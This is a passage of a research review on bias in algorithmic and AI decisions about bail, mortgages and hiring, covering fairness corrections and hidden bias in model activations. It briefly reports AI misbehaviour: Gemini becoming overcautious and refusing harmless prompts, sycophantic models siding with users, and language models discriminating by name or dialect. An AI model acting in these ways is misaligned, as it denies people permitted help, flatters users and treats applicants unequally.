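A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, also on New York bail decisions, was more favourable to algorithms. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study's algorithm distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. If the city detained the riskiest people first, it could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people without an increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

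The two results are compatible because Arnold and colleagues kept the release rate fixed, while this benefit comes from raising it. Suppose judges jail 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants, and a more accurate rule would jail 18 and 9. The rule would jail 12 fewer Black defendants and narrow the gap from 10 percentage points to 9. But Black defendants would be twice as likely as white defendants to be jailed, up from 1.5 times as likely.

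A court gets this benefit only if it uses the extra accuracy to release more people and judges follow the recommendations evenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, sometimes with an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. Arnold and colleagues (2024) cite studies of algorithms used alongside people that found mixed effects on racial disparities.

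### Mortgage rates

Researchers can compare lenders that rely heavily on algorithms with more traditional ones, but they again have to separate discrimination from risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many US mortgages and take over the risk of default in return for a fee based on measures of the borrower's risk. A lender therefore has no default-related reason to charge one borrower more than another with the same fee.

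Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 basis points more for purchase mortgages and 3.6 more for refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $240 a year. They estimated the total cost to these borrowers at $765 million a year. The version published in 2022 revised this to over $450 million.

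The published version also compares fintech lenders, which take applications online and automate much of the process, with other lenders. For mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two groups had similar disparities. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintech lenders had smaller disparities on mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

Automation was therefore associated with a smaller disparity for some loans and with no clear difference in disparity for others. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the algorithms, because borrowers choose their lenders and traditional lenders also use automated systems. Interest-rate data also exclude applicants whom lenders refused.

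### Recruiters, algorithms and both together

Researchers can compare recruiters with an algorithm by having both assess the same job applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities, most of them Black or Hispanic, was over 7 points higher.

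A shortlist with more women is not necessarily fairer, because the AI could have overrated them. But its scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success in the labour market 12 months later, including whether they had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer affected how they scored the rest. But success in the labour market is an imperfect test of ability, because it depends on other employers, who may discriminate too.

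The same technology put many applicants off, especially women. Requiring applicants to record answers with no interviewer present cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer could therefore have fewer women to assess, even if it assessed them more favourably.

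Telling applicants that AI will assess them can instead narrow the gender gap in applications. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which some applicants for a web design job were told that AI would evaluate them and others that a hiring team would. The gender gap in completed applications was 36 percent smaller in the AI group, because more women and fewer men finished.

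The researchers then asked people in the technology sector to score the applications. These evaluators rated women substantially lower than men when they could see names, but equally when they could not. Adding the AI's scores also removed the gap, even with names visible. Hiding names is a much simpler way to equalise the scores, but it could not have affected who completed an application. Together, AI's effects on applicants and evaluators raised the representation of women at the 90th percentile of scores by 160 percent.

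An algorithm can also conduct the interview and leave the decision to a person. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer and half as likely to report gender discrimination, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth. The discrimination figure comes from a survey of applicants, so it does not show whether the gap between women's and men's offers changed.

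*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters, an algorithm and the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of CVs with names, photographs and gender hidden. Before they start, they can look at 100 candidates suggested by an algorithm. The study covers 58,765 jobs and divides the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

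| How Jobindex found the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top suggestions, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions and also searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they picked from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned bias from a period when recruiters still saw names and photographs. They also conclude that looking at the suggestions made recruiters' later searches fairer. The data do not establish this, because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The jobs for which they used the suggestions may have had more suitable women to begin with.

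The ratios also cover everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications, so a shortage of women with the right experience could lower the ratios without any discrimination. Such a shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within the same job category, women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of 87 categories.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

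An algorithm that discriminates as much as people do could still be preferable if its discrimination is easier to find and correct. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary property company that hires more men than women. The company says it values work experience above education, and that men have more experience. If managers judged each applicant on an overall impression, a court would struggle to tell whether experience was the real reason or an excuse.

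If an algorithm ranked the applicants, experts could change one detail of an application and run the algorithm again. They could also examine what the company trained it to predict. Suppose it was trained to predict first-year sales, and that choice put women at a disadvantage. If the experts found that predicting sales over two years removed the disadvantage at little cost in revenue, the company would struggle to defend its choice.

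*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) applies the argument to US employment law, which requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice that caused a disparity. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against women suing Walmart as a group, because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and the women had not shown that the managers used it in a common way. In a current case against Workday, which sells screening software, a federal court called the company's system a "unified policy" and allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed. Kim and Eisler add that plaintiffs can show that a model's results differ by race without understanding how the model works internally.

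Discrimination may also be easier to correct in an algorithm than in human decisions. In a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced average disparate impact by 36 percent, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. A court would have to enforce such quotas judge by judge, whereas a change to an algorithm affects every decision it makes.

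This argument works better for raw gaps than for gaps between equally qualified people, because measuring the second kind requires information about how rejected people would have done. Arnold and colleagues could estimate the disparities in New York because some judges were more lenient than others. If one algorithm with one cut-off decided every case, that variation would disappear, making this kind of discrimination harder to measure unless the court released some high-risk defendants at random.

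Outsiders also seldom have the access that the argument assumes. Kleinberg and colleagues' case depends on rules requiring companies to store an algorithm's training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Kim and Eisler think that a lack of information, rather than a gap in the law, explains why few lawsuits over algorithms have succeeded. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. The plaintiff in the Workday case applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none, but he could not tell from his rejections how the software treated other groups.

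Even researchers with a company's cooperation may lack the data they need. Most applicants in the pymetrics study had not reported their race. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep it from influencing recruiters, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names.

Government agencies could demand such data, but the US government is retreating from this kind of enforcement. Kim and Eisler cite a June 2026 Justice Department memo in which the Trump administration indicated that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims. This leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who usually cannot obtain a company's records until they have filed a lawsuit.

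## Corrections applied to outputs

A company that finds a disparity in its model's decisions can often correct the decisions without retraining the model. It can set a different cut-off for one group, reorder a list of results, block some answers or add an instruction to the prompt. This section also covers post-training on human preferences, because its rewards depend only on the model's answers.

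### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a correction that works with any finished scoring model and leaves its scores unchanged. A lender needs past scores, repayment records and each borrower's group. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of repayers and the share of defaulters it would have approved in each group. It then picks the cut-offs that make each share equal across groups at the lowest cost.

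The method can meet either of two standards. Equal opportunity requires good applicants to have the same chance of approval in every group. Equalized odds, also called equal error rates, adds the same requirement for bad applicants.

The lender in the first worked example approved everyone who scored 0.9 and refused everyone who scored 0.4, which turned away 10 percent of good applicants in group A and 23 percent in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.4 would approve the whole group. To match group A's 10 percent, the lender can hold a lottery that gives each of group B's 40 low scorers a 9 in 16 chance of a loan. To equalise the rates of both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, it could instead approve about one in five of those low scorers and refuse one in eleven of group A's high scorers.

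| Average results (group A, group B) | One cut-off | Equal opportunity | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved, out of 100 | 80, 60 | 80, 82.5 | 72.7, 68.2 |
| Good applicants approved | 90%, 77% | 90%, 90% | 82%, 82% |
| Bad applicants approved | 40%, 20% | 40%, 65% | 36%, 36% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90%, 90% | 90%, 76% | 90%, 84% |

With more finely graded scores, equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group. Equalizing error rates usually still requires a lottery, and it can hurt good applicants in the group that the model predicts better. In the table, the chance of approval for group A's good applicants falls from 90 percent to 82 percent.

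Hardt and colleagues estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They compared the profit under each rule with the profit from setting the most profitable cut-off for each racial group. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3 percent of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equal error rates 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. These figures are more useful for comparing the rules than for estimating a real lender's losses, because the researchers counted a default on any of a borrower's accounts, and defaults on individual new loans were much rarer.

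Hardt and colleagues argue that a lender using a single cut-off has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group. If the lender has to approve good applicants from each group equally often, poor predictions cost it money, which gives it a reason to collect better data. They recommend adjusting the cut-offs only when better data are no longer an option.

The method also depends on a reliable target. A hospital could equalise its errors in predicting patients' costs and still turn away Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it admitted. The method cannot establish why scores differ between groups, either. One credit score might use the language an applicant speaks at home as a stand-in for race, while another uses wealth, which affects repayment directly. Hardt and colleagues prove that the two cases can produce identical statistics on scores, groups and outcomes,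 so the method would make the same correction to both.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Both corrections in the table have a side effect: approved applicants in group B now repay less often than those in group A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They consider three conditions:

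- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The lender's original scores are calibrated, for example, but good applicants average 0.85 in group A and 0.79 in group B. The theorem applies to people who assign scores as well as to algorithms. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

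This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as such White defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that people rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected:

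false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, *v* is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. Suppose *v* is 60 percent and *m* is 35 percent for both groups. The false alarm rate is then 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for White defendants. To lower the Black rate to 28 percent without changing *v*, the tool would have to miss 60 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 35 percent of White reoffenders.

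A court that adjusts its cut-offs therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. If it equalises the error rates, "high risk" will mean a different chance of reoffending in each group, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat the label differently depending on the group. More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict. Better records can too, if heavier policing explains part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent, but a judge cannot learn from a new cut-off how much of the gap policing explains.

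### Cut-offs compared with earlier corrections

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested many researchers' assumption that adjusting cut-offs was a crude fix and that changing the data or the training would work better. They used 11,000 models, most of them trained on US census data to predict things like income and employment. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because some gave the competing methods a more accurate model to start from, or required adjusted cut-offs to produce exactly equal error rates while allowing the other methods some disparity.

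Cruz and Hardt first reset every model's cut-offs to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted only its cut-offs for each group. At every level of disparity, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the other methods. One of those methods, learned fair representations, re-encodes people's data to hide their group. It could reduce the disparity, but accuracy fell sharply.

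In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision maker's goals always come from group-specific cut-offs on each person's probability of success. This holds whether developers intervene in the data, the training or the output. In one example, a method that changed the training ended up applying different cut-offs to the groups, even though it had no access to the protected attribute.

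Some of these optimal rules look unfair to individuals. For example, a lender that must equalise repayment rates among approved borrowers may do best by rejecting the safest applicants in one group. The law also limits explicit group-specific cut-offs in some settings.

These results are evidence against moving a correction upstream merely to equalise error rates. They are less relevant to corrections that supply new information or a better target. Wilms and Heitz treat the available information about each person as fixed, so a fuller credit file could make better trade-offs possible. Cruz and Hardt did not test models that work with images or text.

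### Reordering search results

A recruiter who searches for candidates sees a ranked list, so the order matters as much as who is on it. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reorders such lists by gender. For each search, the system finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and calculates the shares of women and men. It then fills the list from the top, keeping the number of women and men chosen so far between a minimum and a maximum at every position.

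Suppose 60 percent of the qualified candidates are women, but the model gives its highest scores to men. First place goes to the top-scoring man. The top two must include at least one woman (60 percent of two, rounded down), so the highest-scoring woman takes second place. The top three still need only one woman, so third place goes to the man with the next-highest score. The minimum rises to two women in the top four and three in the top five, so women take fourth and fifth place. The top five are then 60 percent women, and within each gender the order still follows the scores.

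LinkedIn tested this correction for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the top 100 places, the less favoured gender's representation rose on average from about 77 to 99 percent of its proportional share. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn adopted the system worldwide.

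Geyik and colleagues did not report how many women were contacted or hired in the test. The target shares come from the people who meet the search criteria, so if a recruiter requires experience that women had less chance to get, the corrected list will reproduce that gap. The simple method LinkedIn used can fail to meet the minimums when there are four or more groups, although Geyik and colleagues developed another that always meets them.

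They chose an output-level correction because it works with any model and can come after other steps that change the list, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. They regard it as a fail-safe that can complement work on the data and training.

### Filters, refusals and Gemini's images of people

A filter checks a prompt or answer, often with a word list or classifier, and blocks whatever it flags. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Both methods can prevent demeaning answers, but they also reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, much as the blocklist removed inoffensive pages about gay people from C4.

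A correction that ignores context can produce historically inaccurate images, as happened with Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024 Google launched a feature that could generate images of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era had received pictures of racially diverse groups, MobileSyrup (2024) reported, and some pictures of the US Founding Fathers included people who were not white.

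Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog probably does not want every result to show the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for prompts that should not produce a range. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

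The same rule was therefore reasonable for one request and wrong for another. A prompt for a dog walker leaves the person's ethnicity open, so the developer has to choose a default. A prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it, and a prompt about a historical group limits it. A correction that adjusts the mix of people in the pictures without taking the prompt into account cannot distinguish these cases.

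### Instructions to ignore race and sex

Telling a language model not to discriminate is easier than using any of these methods. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is current. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan, from a 2023 dataset by Alex Tamkin and others, and produced eight versions of each by changing the person's stated race and gender. A ninth version mentioned neither, which showed how the model would answer without that information.

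The study measured how far each answer moved from this blind one in logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A move of 1.34 logits toward "yes" raises a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 percent.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
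| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know them? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but both models continued to favour Black people. All four instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones. The fourth removed any significant average difference by race or gender and would have passed an audit that compares only group averages, but the individual answers were still far from the blind ones.

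An instruction meant to remove a bias can reverse it. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men of every race. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women. Anti-bias instructions have also failed in more realistic hiring tests.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. The models seldom used it unless the prompt told them to disregard race and gender, and even then they used it in at most 35 percent of cases. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns.

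The researchers therefore also gave each model the answer from a properly blinded copy of itself. Both models usually followed that answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they received no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

A simpler version would remove the protected attributes before the model reads the application. That would be easy in these scenarios, which stated race and gender outright, but a real CV would still contain proxies such as the name of a college.

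### Training on human preferences

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers often train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters reject prejudiced answers, the model learns to give fewer of them. The raters judge only the answers, not how the model arrived at them.

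The evidence on how this affects hiring decisions is indirect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of invented applications to real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The study also compared male and female names for 13 of the models. The table shows the gaps for six of them, in percentage points.

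| Model | Release | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

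GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no significant gap, although two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo was larger than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large US employers. But the comparison is rough because the model's output was "yes" for 91 percent of applicants. The gap looks bigger when measured by rejections, since applicants with Black names were roughly a quarter more likely to be turned down.

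Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, which is plausible but untested. They did not compare any model before and after post-training, and they had only one model from 2023. Later models also differ from it in size and training data. They do not consider the reversal fair, because a screening tool that favours Black names still treats otherwise identical applicants differently.

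A model with a gap near zero can still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applications different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was small because 871 of these decisions favoured the White name and 904 favoured the Black one. Some of the differences may be random, since Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied even when they repeated the same prompt.

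Preference training can also introduce bias. Earlier research has linked it to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Christian and Mazor gave their two models 60 disputes, such as disagreements between roommates, and changed only which side the user claimed as their own. Both models favoured the user's side on average. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when it was told not to be sycophantic.

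## What remains inside a model whose outputs look fair

Correcting a model's answers may leave the associations behind them in place. According to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, AI companies have so far responded to bias by blocking material that they flag as biased. Douglas Guilbeault, whose team studied résumés generated by ChatGPT, calls this "a simplistic approach" and wants the companies to address the bias "at a fundamental level".

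A filter can miss bias like that in the résumés, because a single résumé for a 38-year-old woman contains nothing objectionable and the bias appeared only in averages over thousands. But Guilbeault's team did not look inside ChatGPT or test a filter. Companies also use post-training, which could in principle remove an association. To find out whether it does, researchers have asked models less direct questions and compared their activations.

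### Word vectors

Similar criticism predates chatbots. Older language software gave each word one fixed vector. By 2016 researchers had found that gender corresponded to a direction among these vectors: the step from "man" to "woman" resembled the step from "king" to "queen". A developer could reduce bias by removing each word's component along that direction, which would leave "nurse" no closer to "woman" than to "man".

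In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that methods for debiasing word vectors covered up gender bias without removing it. For example, "nurse" could lose its link to "woman" and still be closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". These methods edited the vectors, so a correction can be superficial even when made before the output.

### The same message in two dialects

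In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated them into standard American English. They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also ran the test with tweets that were not translations of each other, and asked the models directly about African Americans.

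The direct and indirect results contradicted each other. When the prompt named African Americans, the five adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked to them most strongly were all positive, but when it contained only the dialect, the top five were all negative. Across the models, the associations with the dialect came closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study. Prejudice against non-standard English in general could not adequately explain these associations, because texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern.

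Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standard English. When defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second. These figures show that dialect can sway a model, but because no court decides cases this way, they do not measure how large the effect would be in a real trial.

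To test the effect of training with human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives each model linked most strongly with the group, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
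| The words for African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 (no significant change) |

Human feedback widened the gap between the models' overt and covert stereotypes by improving the overt ones. Hofmann and colleagues think the covert ones persisted because developers did not know to look for them. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standardized American English equally.

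This comparison covers only two models, neither of them current. The researchers also measured outputs, reading next-word probabilities rather than activations. The prejudice was hidden only from audits that name a race, and an audit using texts in both dialects would have found it.

### Indirect questions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast for race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to tell who had done something, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. The researchers then adapted a psychological test of automatic associations, giving models a shuffled list of words and asking them to put one of two group labels or names next to each word.

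The score is the sum of the shares of stereotypical choices in the two halves of the list, minus 1. In one of GPT-4's answers, "girl" went with five of seven humanities words and "boy" with five of seven science words, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

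They also had models choose between people. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It was more likely to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. Decisions like this were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations. Because each answer has to give one person each role, even a slight bias can decide every case. But recruiters also compare candidates side by side, and an audit that scores one application at a time could miss such a bias.

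*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
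| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Models released after Bai and colleagues' study still showed the associations, although newer systems have since replaced those models too. The result for Claude is the most informative because the same model, with the same weights, produced both scores. An association in the weights can therefore reach the answer under one setting and mostly stay out of it under another. Reasoning did not weaken associations in general, since it had no such effect on neutral words like "cause", which people associate with bad things because the word often appears next to them.

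Some of the scores may not be about people. Apsel and Jones note that "dark" and "light" have positive and negative meanings unrelated to skin, and reasoning changed the skin-tone score least. This ambiguity may also affect post-training, since Sun, Mao and colleagues found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-trained models overlook race in their early processing when the context is ambiguous.

### Before and after fine-tuning

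A language model processes text through a series of layers that each update the activations. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) compared these activations before and after training three small open models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. They used neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" and generated 60 continuations for each occupation. An occupation's score was the number of continuations about a woman minus the number about a man, divided by the total. The training moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17.

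The researchers then used word pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction in each layer, and measured where each occupation fell along it. After the training, the occupations were closer together along this direction than before, but still further apart than along random directions. Their order still matched the bias of the original model's answers. The training had weakened the association between gender and occupation inside the model, but much less than it had changed the answers.

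To check whether the original model used this direction, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed it from the activations in every layer. In Llama 3.1, a measure of how strongly the answers divided occupations by gender fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The direction therefore helped cause the stereotyped answers.

The remaining association affected the model's output in one realistic task. Fine-tuning reduced bias in short reading exercises for English learners, but not in bedtime stories. Stereotypes also returned when the researchers told the fine-tuned model to describe people according to 1950s gender roles. This is weaker evidence of hidden bias, because the model may have been using historical information to follow the instruction, whereas nobody asked for stereotypes in the bedtime stories.

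Post-training can also increase the influence of group membership. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Post-trained models selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In ten pairs of models with and without post-training, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

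The disability penalty grew during post-training partly because the models had hardly distinguished between candidates on any grounds before it. Post-training also made each qualification count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much, so the penalty shrank relative to the weight of qualifications.

The study by Wang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only covers up what was already in the model. In the largest version of OLMo 3 they examined, post-training changed how the activations for each group affected the odds of hiring. In the last layer, the shift favoured Black and female candidates and slightly disadvantaged disabled ones. Disability appeared less often than race or gender in the safety examples used for post-training, especially in those that advocated equal treatment. That could explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this by retraining a model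 with more examples about disability.

### Equal approval rates for mortgages

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports the most direct test of hidden bias in a financial decision. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England employees and does not represent the Bank's views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

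Gemma 3, an open model from Google, approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. It reached different decisions in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. An audit of these decisions would find no discrimination.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's activations just before it answered. They subtracted the activations for each White-named application from those for its Black-named counterpart and averaged the differences. The length of this average difference rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

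Activations as a whole tend to grow from layer to layer, which seems to account for much of the rise in the difference. The difference was about 1 percent of the activations' size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

The activations also have to differ if the model reads the name at all. To test whether this difference could affect a decision, the researchers steered the model on 100 of the pairs by adding the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to its activations. Without steering, the model had approved 32 of the White-named applications in these pairs. In some middle layers, the strongest steering turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on approved applications with Black names, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

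As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller and far fewer decisions were reversed, which suggests that the names' racial associations mattered, not just the change of name. They also found that someone could deliberately make Gemma 3 discriminate by name.

Two other models also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference. Steering changed Qwen 2.5's decisions too, but the asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's, with the largest effect on applicants with Black names. The direction of the effect therefore differs between models. Llama 3.1 gave no reliable result because, after steering, it put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers.

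### How much the steering test can establish

A push of 40 times the average difference may put the model into a state that no name on a real application would produce. If the average difference is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, the push is about 40 percent. Llama's incoherent answers are a sign that pushing the activations can disrupt the model.

But damage alone cannot explain the results for Gemma. The push toward the White average was as strong as the push toward the Black average, yet it left most approvals of Black-named applicants in place. The direction of the push must matter, at least for these applications.

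The placebo is less convincing on this point. Its average differences were shorter, so multiplying them by the same numbers produced a weaker push. A better control would use a vector of equal length that has nothing to do with race. Length also complicates another test, in which the researchers added differences from late layers to a middle layer and reversed all 32 approvals with a multiple of only 10. They conclude that the late differences still carry information relevant to the decision. But those differences are much longer, so a multiple of 10 may have been a stronger push than it appears.

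The small sample leaves more doubt about how widely the effect applies than about its size. If steering reverses nearly all of 32 approvals, chance is not a plausible explanation. But all 32 came from one prompt about one kind of loan, and they cannot show how the effect varies between stronger and weaker applicants.

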